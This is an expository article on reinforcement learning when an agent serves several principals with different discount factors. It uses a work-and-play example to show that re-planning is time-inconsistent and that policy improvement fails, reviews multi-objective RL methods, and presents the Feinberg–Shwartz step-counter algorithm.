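# Reinforcement learning for several principals with different discount factors

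## Two principals, two discount factors: the problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, such as a program or a robot, can learn from experience to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In the textbook case, a single reward function covers everything the designer wants, but many agents serve more than one party. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a household robot that works for a married couple. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, mention climate policy and the fair allocation of resources.

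A principal is a party on whose behalf the agent acts. Each principal has a reward function and a discount factor, which sets how much less a reward is worth to that principal if it arrives later. The same mathematics applies to an agent with several objectives of its own, such as speed and safety, so an objective can also count as a principal. Most methods for combining principals allow their reward functions to differ but assume that they all have the same discount factor. Without that assumption, some of the most familiar facts about reinforcement learning no longer hold, even in a problem with one state and two actions.

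### Markov decision processes and discounting

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes the current state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The process then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, regard this as a restriction on the state rather than on the process, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

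The agent's aim is a large discounted return. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the return from the start is

G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A higher factor means more patience. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value; with a factor of 0.5 it keeps about 0.1%. A constant reward of c at every step, forever, has a return of c/(1 − γ).

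Discounting is partly a convenience that keeps an infinite sum finite. Bahmani and colleagues also stress its behavioural meaning: people value a dollar today above a dollar tomorrow. If the factor describes such a preference, two people need not share it, and the factor alone can change which policy is best. Feinberg and He (2026), in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, restate a known result for finite MDPs that the range of discount factors splits into finitely many intervals, and the set of optimal policies stays the same within each interval but changes at the boundaries. Two principals with identical reward functions can therefore disagree about what the agent should do only because one is more patient.

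A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value V(s) is the expected return from state s under that rule. Returns at successive steps obey a simple recursion, Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁: the return now is the reward now plus the discounted return from the next step. Taking expectations on both sides yields the Bellman equation. For the best attainable values it reads

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

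where the sum runs over the possible next states. Most algorithms in the field solve this equation or approximate its solution.

### Kinds of policy

Policies differ in how much of the past they use. A stationary policy chooses actions, possibly at random, using only the current state. A time-dependent policy may also use the number of steps taken so far. It is eventually stationary if it stops changing after a finite number of steps. A history-dependent policy may use all earlier states and actions.

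Papers use different names for these policies. Feinberg and He call a time-dependent policy a "Markov policy", defined as a sequence of decision rules, one for each step. Bahmani and colleagues use "counting strategy", and other authors call an eventually stationary policy "N-stationary". Pitis describes a policy that plays on the first step and works on all the others as "non-Markovian", although it is a Markov policy by Feinberg and He's definition.

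### Combining several principals

Suppose principal i has the reward function rᵢ and the discount factor γᵢ. Every policy then has one value for each principal. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good for every principal and strictly better for at least one (*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, 2026). A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal. There are usually many such policies, including some that are excellent for one principal and very bad for the rest, so Pareto optimality rarely determines which policy to choose.

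Scalarisation, the turning of several values into one number, does settle it. The commonest form is a weighted sum:

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ.

This is the summed criterion when each Vᵢ uses principal i's own discount factor. If all the weights are positive, any policy that maximises the sum is Pareto optimal, because a policy that dominated it would have a larger sum. Bahmani and colleagues study the sum with all weights equal to 1, which they call social welfare. This loses no generality, because multiplying a principal's rewards by a number has the same effect as weighting that principal by it.

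If all the principals have the same discount factor γ, their contributions at step t add up to γᵗ(w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ). A single principal with discount factor γ and reward function w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ would contribute the same amount, so the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP.

Some papers use a separate discount factor for each objective, including *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026). In the latter, however, the policy to be learned depends only on the state. That restriction is harmless in an ordinary MDP, but the reason depends on there being only one discount factor.

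### Why one discount factor allows a stationary policy

Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reinforcement Learning* that every discounted MDP with finitely many actions, bounded rewards and a finite or countable set of states has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. From every starting state, this policy does at least as well as any policy that depends on the time step or the full history.

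The main step of the proof concerns an agent that started in s, took action a, received a reward and arrived in s′. Its policy for the remaining steps may depend on that first move. But an agent that starts in s′ could follow the same policy by acting as if the first move had happened, and by the Markov property it would earn the same rewards with the same probabilities. So the best that the first agent can still achieve is γV(s′), whatever came before s′. An agent therefore does as well as possible if it picks, in each state s, an action that maximises r(s, a) plus the expected γV(s′), and this rule is the same at every time step.

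With a single discount factor γ, the best plan from a given state is the same at every step. At step 100, the remaining rewards have weights γ¹⁰⁰, γ¹⁰¹, γ¹⁰² and so on. Dividing them all by γ¹⁰⁰ gives 1, γ, γ² and so on, which are the weights at step 0, and dividing by a positive constant doesn't change which plan is better.

This is closely related to time consistency, the property that a plan judged best today is still judged best when its later steps arrive. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier paper by Pitis, formalizes this property as dynamic consistency. If two plans begin with the same action, the agent should prefer the first plan today exactly when it will prefer the rest of that plan tomorrow, after taking the action. Pitis derives directly from this axiom that a stationary optimal policy exists. If a policy is optimal, then it is also optimal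 to apply its first-step rule once and then start the policy from its beginning. Repeating the argument gives a policy that applies the first-step rule forever. The derivation also assumes that the difference events make shrinks toward zero as they move further into the future.

With two different discount factors, the division no longer works. At step t, the principals' rewards have weights γ₁ᵗ and γ₂ᵗ, and dividing both by the same constant cannot make them both 1.

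### The work-and-play problem

To illustrate the problem, Pitis describes a procrastinator who has two objectives, work and play. The arithmetic is the same if the objectives belong to two people who share an agent.

The problem has one state, and at every step the agent either plays or works. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 to the impatient principal only, and working gives a reward of 0.3 to the patient principal only. The impatient principal has a discount factor of 0.5 and the patient principal 0.9. Both have a weight of 1 in the summed criterion.

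If the agent plays forever, the impatient principal's return is 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00. If it works forever, the patient principal's return is 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00. Playing once and then working gives the impatient principal 0.5 and the patient principal 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, because work starts one step late. A second step of play adds 0.25 to the impatient principal's return and reduces the patient principal's to 0.81 × 3.00 = 2.43.

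| Plan | Impatient principal | Patient principal | Summed criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Playing once and then working is the best of these four plans, and of all possible plans. The agent's actions never change the state, so each step contributes separately to the sum and the agent can choose the larger contribution every time. At the first step, playing contributes 0.5 and working 0.3. At the second, playing contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so working is better by 0.02, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table. At the third, the contributions are 0.125 and 0.243. Each step of delay multiplies the ratio of play's contribution to work's by 0.5/0.9 = 5/9, so working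 remains better at every later step.

The weights affect when it is best to stop playing, but no finite weight makes it best to play forever. The best plan has three steps of play when the impatient principal's weight is 2, and none when it is below 0.6.

### What re-planning does

Now suppose the agent does not commit to the plan. At every step, it maximises the summed criterion again with the original weights, as if that step were the first. This is re-planning, and an agent does it if its designer tells it to maximise the sum at all times.

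At the first step the agent finds that playing once and then working is worth 3.20, and it plays. One step later it faces the same state, the same actions and the same weights, so it gets the same answer: play now, work from the next step on. It plays again. The step at which work begins is always the next one, and the agent ends up playing forever. By the summed criterion at the first step this is worth 1.00, the worst of the four plans in the table. (It is not quite the worst plan there is. Working once and then playing forever is worth 0.80.)

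The agent calculated correctly at each step, but its criterion changed between steps. After the first step, the remainder of the original sum is 0.5 times the impatient principal's future return plus 0.9 times the patient principal's. Under this weighting, working forever is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while one more step of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the original plan is to work. Re-planning resets both multipliers to 1. Working forever is then worth 3.00 and one more step of play followed by work is worth 3.20, so the agent plays. The summed criterion is not time consistent when the discount factors differ, even though each principal alone is. The agent's behaviour looks like what economists call present bias, an extra weight on immediate rewards.

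Pareto optimality offers no protection here. Playing forever is Pareto optimal, because every other plan gives the impatient principal less than 1.00.

### What a stationary policy can achieve

One way to rule out endless postponement is to insist on a stationary policy and look for the best one. With a single state, a stationary policy amounts to a single number p, the probability of playing, which is the same at every step. The impatient principal's expected return is then p × 1.00 and the patient principal's is (1 − p) × 3.00, so the summed criterion equals

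p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p.

This sum is largest at p = 0, where the agent always works and the total is 3.00. Choosing at random lowers the total, so no stationary policy, meaning one that treats all steps alike, can reach 3.20.

Some stationary policies are also Pareto-dominated. If the agent tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between work and play, the impatient principal expects 0.50 and the patient one 1.50. Playing once and then working also gives the impatient principal 0.50, but it gives the patient one 2.70. The coin-tossing policy does worse because it spreads play over all dates, including late ones, when the impatient principal hardly values play and the patient one still minds the lost work.

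### Should the first plan bind, whose patience counts, and what must the agent remember?

There is a good case for holding the agent to its first plan, because doing so is worth more than re-planning at every step. At the first step, the plan is worth 3.20 and re-planning 1.00. At every later step, judged afresh from that step, steady work is worth 3.00 and re-planning is still worth 1.00. But there is no obvious reason why preferences at the first step should settle what happens at all the others. If someone had switched the agent on one step later, the one step of play would also have come one step later. Pitis, who goes on to prove that ordinary reward functions cannot in general reconcile different discount factors with time consistency and a few other axioms, is wary of binding plans over long horizons. He argues that preferences change and that the present generation should not be "stuck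 implementing the preferences of our ancestors". This concern is strongest when the principals at later steps are different people. In a household with the same two principals throughout, it is less clear who would object.

In the long run, a binding plan favors the patient principal. By the tenth step after the start, the impatient principal's reward has fallen to about 0.3% of its initial weight relative to the patient one's, although the impatient principal would value play at that step, once it arrived, as much as it did at the start. Imposing one discount factor on both principals favors the impatient one in this example, because under any shared factor the agent compares 0.5 for play with 0.3 for work at every step and plays forever. Even if the shared factor is the patient principal's own 0.9, the agent values playing forever at 5.00 and work at 3.00, so the patient principal gets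 nothing.

The best plan requires the agent to know whether the first step is over. An agent that cannot tell can only follow stationary policies and loses 0.20 of the 3.20. Pitis describes what the agent lacks as a memory of having played, but in this example a step counter is enough. The counter can stop after one step, so the policy is eventually stationary. In a larger problem, the difference between a counter and a memory of past events could be large, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

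## Multi-objective reinforcement learning with one shared discount factor

The standard model for agents with several rewards comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning. It is an ordinary MDP except that each action yields a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective, so there is still only one discount factor. Röpke's doctoral thesis on the subject, *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (2026), defines the model this way.

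A policy's value is then also a vector, with one expected return per objective. The methods differ mainly in how they use these vectors to make a decision, and several of the results they rely on depend on all objectives sharing one discount factor.

### What the designer knows about the weights

If the designer knows the weights in advance and wants to maximise a weighted sum of the returns, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes three situations in which this reduction is not available. The weights may be unknown while the agent learns and become known only when it has to act, for instance because they depend on future prices. They may never become explicit, because a person wants to look at the options and pick one. Or the designer may know how to combine the returns, but the formula is not a weighted sum.

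Fairness is a common reason for using another formula. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, sort the users' returns from lowest to highest and take a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest return. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, returns of 4 and 5 score 4.4, while returns of 1 and 9 score only 4.2 despite their larger total. The score rises whenever any user's return rises, so a policy that maximises it is Pareto-optimal.

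A function that turns a vector of returns into a score is a utility function. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, recommend that designers start from what they know about this function and work out which policies the agent needs to consider. The 2014 survey gives the answer for the main cases:

| Utility function | May the agent randomise? | Policies that are enough |
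|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Makes no difference | Deterministic stationary policies |
| Any increasing function | Yes | Random mixtures of deterministic stationary policies |
| Any increasing function | No | Deterministic policies that may change over time |

In a random mixture, the agent picks one of several policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. The claims in the top two rows are false for the work-and-play problem, which has two discount factors. Playing forever is worth 1.00 and working forever is worth 3.00, so a mixture of the two is worth at most 3.00, while playing once and then working is worth 3.20.

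### The Pareto front and the convex coverage set

When the weights are unknown, the agent has to prepare a set of policies. The required size of the set depends on the utility functions it has to serve. Röpke describes a traffic light with four settings, worth (−10, 9), (−8, 7), (−12, 7) and (−9, 7.5). The first number is minus the delay in minutes per vehicle, and the second is a safety score. All the other settings dominate (−12, 7), which is the slowest and no safer than any of them. None of the remaining three dominates another, so they make up the Pareto front.

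However, a weighted sum with positive weights never selects (−9, 7.5). The midpoint of (−10, 9) and (−8, 7) is (−9, 8), which has the same delay as (−9, 7.5) and more safety. At least one of the two endpoints scores at least as high as the midpoint, and the midpoint scores higher than (−9, 7.5). An agent that only has to maximize weighted sums can therefore leave this setting out and keep only the convex coverage set, which contains the vectors that no weighted average of the others dominates.

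Someone who refuses any delay above 9 minutes and any safety score below 7.5 would still want the missing setting, (−9, 7.5). But if the controller may randomise and only averages matter, it can use (−10, 9) on half the days and (−8, 7) on the other half. This averages to (−9, 8), which has the same delay as the missing setting and a higher safety score. Röpke notes that the convex coverage set and the Pareto front coincide when such averages are attainable.

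### Utility of the average or average utility

A separate choice is whether to maximize the utility of the expected returns or the expected utility of the returns. Suppose an agent can either toss a coin and give 10 to the winner, or give 4 to each of two principals, and utility is the lower of the two returns. The coin toss gives each principal an expected return of 5, so it is better if the agent maximizes the utility of the expected returns. But every toss leaves one principal with nothing, so its expected utility is 0, and giving 4 to each is better if the agent maximizes expected utility.

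The literature calls these criteria scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR). Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, associate SER with a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about average performance, and ESR with a patient who will undergo a treatment only once. They also discuss a criterion that applies the utility function to the reward at each step and then adds up the results.

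Their example shows how much the timescale can matter. Three employees share three tasks that expose them to toxic substances. Apart from random variation, the most skilled employee receives a dose of 17.5 per day on the most toxic task. The utility function for a single day falls steeply around a dose of 25, so this dose looks safe. Over a 30-day month the doses add up to 525, which is above the level of around 400 where the utility function for a whole month falls steeply.

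With one shared discount factor, all three criteria select the same policies for a weighted sum, which is one reason weighted sums are convenient. With different discount factors, SER and ESR still agree, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The step-by-step criterion may not agree with them, because it combines the principals' rewards into one number before discounting, so each principal's factor can no longer be applied to that principal's reward alone.

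### Pareto Q-learning

For every state s and action a, ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking a in s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step, the agent moves Q(s, a) toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′.

With reward vectors there is usually no single maximum. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, therefore store a set of vectors for each state and action. Their algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, can learn the whole Pareto front in a single run if the agent tries every action in every state often enough. When each action has a predictable next state, one step works as follows:

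1. The agent takes action a in state s and observes a reward vector and the next state s′.
2. It gathers the vectors for all actions in s′ into one set, removes every vector that another one dominates, and stores the rest as N(s, a).
3. It updates R(s, a), the average of the reward vectors it has received so far for a in s.
4. The vectors for s and a are now R(s, a) + γv, for every v in N(s, a).

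Q-learning updates an estimate by moving it a little way toward a new value, but it is unclear how to move one set of vectors toward another set of a different size. Storing the average immediate reward separately from the set of future vectors avoids this problem, because the agent averages only the rewards and replaces the set as a whole.

The agent also has to choose actions while learning, which means comparing sets of vectors. One option is to compare their hypervolumes. The hypervolume of a set is the size of the region between a fixed reference point and the vectors in the set, so it is larger when the set contains better or more varied trade-offs.

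For example, in a work-and-play problem with a shared discount factor of 0.9, playing at the last step is worth (0.5, 0) and working is worth (0, 0.3). Neither dominates, so the agent keeps both. One step earlier, playing is worth (0.5, 0) plus 0.9 times either of these, which gives (0.95, 0) or (0.5, 0.27). Working gives (0.45, 0.3) or (0, 0.57).

Suppose a user picks (0.5, 0.27). The agent looks for the action and the stored future vector that produce it, which are playing and (0, 0.3). It plays, makes (0, 0.3) its new target, and works at the next step. The policy is not stationary, because the agent has to remember its target.

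None of the four vectors dominates another, and the same is true over longer periods. With ten steps there are 1,024 plans, each with a different vector on the Pareto front, although a user whose utility is a weighted sum needs only two of these plans, playing throughout and working throughout. Siddique and colleagues note that the number of Pareto-optimal policies can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

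Van Moffaert and Nowé use one discount factor, but the recursion would also work with a separate one for each component, because multiplying each component by its own positive number does not change which vectors dominate.

### Recent developments

Some newer algorithms avoid storing large sets. Röpke's Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation breaks the search for the front into a series of single-objective problems. It sets a minimum return for each objective and looks for a Pareto-optimal policy that exceeds all the minimums. If it finds one, it adds that policy's return vector to the front. Either way, it rules out part of the space in which other Pareto-optimal vectors might lie. Röpke also develops a version of Q-learning that keeps whole distributions of returns, which are useful for ESR because an average return does not contain enough information.

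Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, study the theory behind set-valued methods. In their Bellman equation, each vector attainable from a state is an immediate vector plus γ times a vector attainable from the next state, averaged over the possible actions and next states. They find that vectors chosen separately for each state cannot always be achieved by one policy. Suppose states A and B both lead to C, where the agent can reward either of two principals. The vector chosen for A may require rewarding one principal at C, and the vector chosen for B may require rewarding the other. A time-dependent policy has only one rule for C at the second step, so it cannot do both. Feinstein and colleagues therefore also write a Bellman equation for sets of complete value functions, each of which belongs to a single policy.

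In larger problems, a common approach is to train one neural network, called a preference-conditioned policy, for all weights. The network takes the weights as input alongside the state, so a user can change them without retraining it. Röpke describes several ways to choose weights for training, the simplest of which is to draw them at random.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, point out that weighted sums tend to select only the corners of the Pareto front, and that a small change in the weights can make the agent jump from one corner to another. Kubo and colleagues instead use a utility function that measures how far each return falls short of an upper bound and mainly penalises the largest weighted shortfall. They prove that each set of weights then leads to exactly one Pareto-optimal vector, and that this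 vector changes gradually with the weights.

In each round, their algorithm calculates how much the utility would rise if each return were slightly higher, and uses these numbers as temporary weights on the objectives' rewards. The weighted sum is an ordinary reward function, and the algorithm improves the policy for it without moving too far from the previous policy. On eight standard test problems, the neural-network version had the best average rank by hypervolume among the methods they compared, although the proofs cover only finite MDPs without neural networks. Every round discounts the summed rewards with one factor, so the method cannot use separate factors without changes.

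### Occupancy measures

Kubo and colleagues consider only stationary policies. With one discount factor they lose nothing by this, and occupancy measures explain why. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) of a policy is the share of discounted time that the agent spends taking action a in state s:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ × (probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps t. The factor 1 − γ makes all the shares add up to 1. Principal i's expected return is

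Vᵢ = Σ μ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where the sum now runs over all states and actions. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value for every principal.

Take any policy, even one that uses the full history, and let ρ(s) be the total of μ(s, a) over all actions in s. Now define a stationary policy that takes a in s with probability μ(s, a)/ρ(s). To see that it has the same occupancy measure, consider where the time in a state s′ comes from. The agent either starts in s′ or arrives there one step after being somewhere else, so

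ρ(s′) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a),

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The new policy splits the time in each state between actions in the same proportions as the old one, so the same totals ρ also satisfy this equation for the new policy. Because γ is less than 1, the equation has only one solution. The two policies therefore spend the same share of discounted time in every state and on every action.

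Stationary randomized policies therefore reach every achievable value vector. Siddique and colleagues use this to prove that some stationary policy is optimal for their fairness score, and they note that the result holds for any increasing function of the expected returns.

The best stationary policy can depend on the starting state. Siddique and colleagues give an example in which the best policy from one state takes a certain action in the next state, but an agent that starts in that next state should take a different action. An agent that arrives there later has already collected rewards, and these affect which user is worse off. A non-linear utility function can therefore make a plan time-inconsistent even if everyone has the same discount factor.

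With two discount factors, a policy has two occupancy measures, and a stationary policy may be unable to match both measures of a policy that changes over time. Suppose a policy plays once and then works forever. The first step makes up 10% of discounted time for the patient principal, whose discount factor is 0.9, and 50% for the impatient one, whose factor is 0.5. A stationary policy in the work-and-play problem has the same probability of playing at every step, so play takes up the same share of discounted time for both principals. If this share is 10%, the patient principal gets the desired 2.70, but the impatient one gets 0.10 instead of 0.50. If it is 50%, the impatient principal gets 0.50, but the patient one gets 1.50 instead of 2.70.

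### The work-and-play problem with a shared factor

With equal weights and a shared factor, the agent plays forever, which is worth 1.00 with the principals' real factors. The designer can improve on this by multiplying each principal's weight by 1/(1 − γᵢ), because a constant reward c is worth c/(1 − γᵢ) to principal i. The weights become 2 for the impatient principal and 10 for the patient one. The weighted reward is then 0.5 × 2 = 1.00 for play and 0.3 × 10 = 3.00 for work, so the agent works forever. With the real factors this is worth 3.00, the most any stationary policy can achieve.

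The correction is exact here because, in a problem with one state, each principal's expected reward under a stationary policy is the same at every step. With several states, the rewards can change with the state, and then no single multiplier is right for every policy.

Even in this simple problem, the correction does not lead to 3.20. An agent with fixed weights and a shared discount factor values play relative to work the same way at every step, so its best plan is either to always play or to always work. The only exception is an exact tie, for example with a weight of 0.6 on the impatient principal and 1 on the patient one. All plans then have the same score, including playing once and then working, whose true value with equal weights is 3.20, and working once and then playing forever, whose true value is 0.80.

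A non-linear utility function does not solve the problem either. With a shared factor of 0.9, playing once and then working has the same value vector, (0.50, 2.70), as the stationary policy that plays with a probability of 10% at every step. Any function of the expected returns therefore scores the two policies equally, but with the real factors the first is worth 3.20 and the second 2.80.

### Why policy improvement fails

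One could instead keep both discount factors and use them in a standard algorithm such as policy iteration. Policy iteration calculates the value of the current policy and then, in every state, switches to the action that would be best if the agent followed the current policy from the next step on. In an ordinary MDP, the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state.

For two principals, the algorithm could calculate each value with that principal's own factor and choose the action with the largest

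w₁(r₁ + γ₁V₁(s′)) + w₂(r₂ + γ₂V₂(s′)),

averaged over the possible next states s′. In the work-and-play problem with equal weights, this produces the following:

| Current policy | Values (impatient, patient) | Play now | Work now | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work forever | (0.00, 3.00) | 3.20 | 3.00 | Play forever |
| Play forever | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0.80 | Play forever |

The supposed improvement reduces the summed criterion from 3.00 to 1.00, and the algorithm then stops because no change at a single step looks better. Playing for one step and then working is worth 3.20, but a stationary policy has only one rule for the only state, so switching to play at the first step also means playing at every later step.

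The usual proof of policy improvement starts from the Bellman equation for a given policy, which Feinstein and colleagues prove for vectors with a shared discount factor. With separate factors, the equation still holds because each component has its own recursion, but a later step of the proof fails.

With one principal, let V be the value of the old policy, and let r, r′ and r″ be the rewards that the new policy collects in s and in the states s′ and s″ that follow. Leaving out the averages over next states, the choice of the new action guarantees that

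V(s) ≤ r + γV(s′).

The same is true one step later, so V(s′) ≤ r′ + γV(s″). Multiplying this by γ and substituting it into the first inequality gives

V(s) ≤ r + γr′ + γ²V(s″).

Repeating the substitution forever turns the right-hand side into the return of the new policy, which must therefore be at least V(s).

With two principals, the choice of the new action guarantees that

w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s) ≤ w₁(r₁ + γ₁V₁(s′)) + w₂(r₂ + γ₂V₂(s′)).

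The proof must next replace w₁γ₁V₁(s′) + w₂γ₂V₂(s′) with something at least as large. But the algorithm chose the new action in s′ using the weights w₁ and w₂, not w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. The substitution is valid if the discount factors are equal, because the two pairs of weights are then proportional. If the factors differ, an action can increase the weighted sum under one pair and decrease it under the other.

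In the example, playing looks better than working with weights of 1 and 1, by 3.20 to 3.00, but it is worse with weights of 0.5 and 0.9, by 2.68 to 2.70, so the substitution fails at the second step. A second step of play reduces the total from 3.20 to 3.18, a third reduces it to 3.06, and a fourth to 2.91, which is below the old policy's 3.00. The total continues to fall toward 1.00 as the agent keeps playing.

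The same error can occur in any method that learns a separate value for each principal, adds the values with fixed weights and takes the action with the highest total at each step.

### Papers that write one factor per objective

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* trains language models to solve mathematics problems and answer questions with few calls to outside tools, such as a Python interpreter or a search engine. Its two objectives are accuracy and efficient tool use. The formula for the expected returns gives each objective its own discount factor, but the training algorithm uses neither.

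The model makes several attempts at the same question and receives both rewards at the end of each attempt. In the first stage of training, the algorithm takes a weighted sum of the two rewards and multiplies it by a factor that depends on how much the model's recent results have increased the hypervolume. In the second stage, it ranks the attempts by Pareto dominance and uses the weights only to break ties. In both stages, it scores each attempt as a whole and does not discount the rewards.

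The experiments do not assign a value to either discount factor. The γ they set to 0.5 is a smoothing constant for the running average of hypervolume gains.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a small model trained on both objectives reached 80.0% accuracy with an average of 0.9 tool calls, compared with 77.8% and 2.1 calls for a model trained for accuracy alone. This is evidence that the ranking method can balance accuracy and tool use, but the experiments did not test objectives with different discount factors.

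Applying the discount factors in the definition would have made the balance between the objectives depend on the length of the attempt, even with fixed weights. With a factor of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.98 for tool use, an accuracy reward at the end of a 100-step attempt would keep about 37% of its value, and a tool-use reward about 13%.

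## Feinberg and Shwartz: maximising a sum of differently discounted rewards

If an MDP is finite and fully known, an agent can maximise the summed criterion exactly, using each principal's own discount factor. The method comes from operations research. Feinberg and Shwartz (1994) proved in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* that some optimal policy is eventually stationary, and gave an algorithm for computing it.

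### Falling costs and other motives

The applications that Feinberg and Shwartz list, such as investments, production and projects of different lengths, need not involve several people. Their later handbook chapter, *Mixed Criteria*, explains how different discount factors arise when some costs fall at a steady rate. Suppose a company discounts money with a factor of 0.95 per year and the price of computing power falls by 30% per year. Computing power that costs c today will cost 0.7ⁿc in year n, which is worth 0.95ⁿ × 0.7ⁿc = 0.665ⁿc today. The company's revenue then has a discount factor of 0.95 and its computing costs one of 0.665, as if they belonged to two principals.

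Learning can have the same effect. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, considers costs that fall and level off as people gain experience, following a curve such as c₁ + c₂bⁿ with b below 1. Discounting by a factor of β turns this into c₁βⁿ + c₂(βb)ⁿ, a sum with two discount factors.

Whether the first plan should be kept to depends partly on where the discount factors come from. In the computing example, re-planning each year with the original weights would be a factual error, because it would assume that the price had gone back up to c. A plan made in the first year uses the right prices throughout. When the factors describe how patient different people are, no such fact determines whether to keep to the first plan.

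### Adding the step number to the state

A time-dependent policy becomes stationary if the state includes the number of steps taken so far. The problem can then be written as an ordinary MDP with one discount factor.

Number the principals from most to least patient, so that γ₁ > γ₂ > γ₃ and so on, and multiply each principal's rewards by that principal's weight. (If two principals have the same factor, add their rewards together and treat them as one.) Then replace each state s with the pairs (s, 0), (s, 1), (s, 2) and so on, where the second number counts the steps. An action that used to lead from s to s′ now leads from (s, n) to (s′, n + 1) with the same probability. The new discount factor is γ₁, the largest of the original ones, and the new reward is

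r₁(s, a) + (γ₂/γ₁)ⁿ r₂(s, a) + (γ₃/γ₁)ⁿ r₃(s, a) + …

At step n, discounting multiplies this reward by γ₁ⁿ, which gives γ₁ⁿr₁ + γ₂ⁿr₂ + γ₃ⁿr₃ + …. This is the step's contribution to the summed criterion, so every policy has the same value in both problems. Using the largest factor keeps the new rewards bounded, because none of the ratios is above 1. With a smaller factor, some ratios would be above 1 and the rewards could grow without limit.

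The new problem has a countably infinite set of states, so the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues still applies and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. In the original problem, this corresponds to a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the step number. An agent maximising the summed criterion therefore never has to randomise or remember earlier states or actions.

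Policy improvement, which fails when each state has only one rule, also works again. If the agent starts with a plan to work forever in the work-and-play problem, it switches to play at step 0, as before. But step 1 is now a different state, where the reward for play is only 0.5 × 5/9 = 0.28. Playing there is worth 0.28 + 2.70 = 2.98, less than the 3.00 for work, so the agent continues to work. One round of improvement therefore finds the best plan.

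Re-planning amounts to resetting the counter to 0 before every decision. If the counter keeps running, the plan is time-consistent in the enlarged problem, but only because the counter tracks how much less weight the impatient principal now has.

### Nearly optimal and exactly optimal policies

Feinberg and Shwartz show that stationary policies can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount even in finite models, and that randomising does not always close the gap. The work-and-play problem, where the gap is 0.20, is an example.

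When the rewards are bounded, it is easy to find an eventually stationary policy that is close to optimal, because discounting leaves very little value after a late enough step. Carmon describes the brute-force method, which plans the steps before that point exactly and uses any stationary policy for the rest. In the work-and-play problem, the discounted rewards from step 55 on total less than 0.01, so an agent that plans steps 0 to 54 exactly loses less than 0.01 whatever it does later. A smaller error requires planning more steps, and the method gives no basis for choosing between long-run policies.

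For finite models, Feinberg and Shwartz prove the stronger result that an exactly optimal policy can become stationary after finitely many steps. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* contains a version for problems with constraints. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (*Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games*, 2026) find step counters similarly useful in games where two players have different discount factors and one can pay the other to cooperate.

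### The algorithm

The algorithm first works out what the agent should do in the long run and then plans the early steps backwards from there. Carmon sets it out as follows:

1. Solve the MDP for principal 1, the most patient one, alone. In each state, keep the actions that are optimal for this principal.
2. For every other action, calculate what principal 1 loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. Let L be the smallest of these losses.
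3. For each of the other principals, calculate the best and the worst possible value in every state. Let Dₖ be the largest difference between the two for principal k.
4. Find the first step n at which L > (γ₂/γ₁)ⁿD₂ + (γ₃/γ₁)ⁿD₃ + … From this step on, allow only the actions kept in the first stage.
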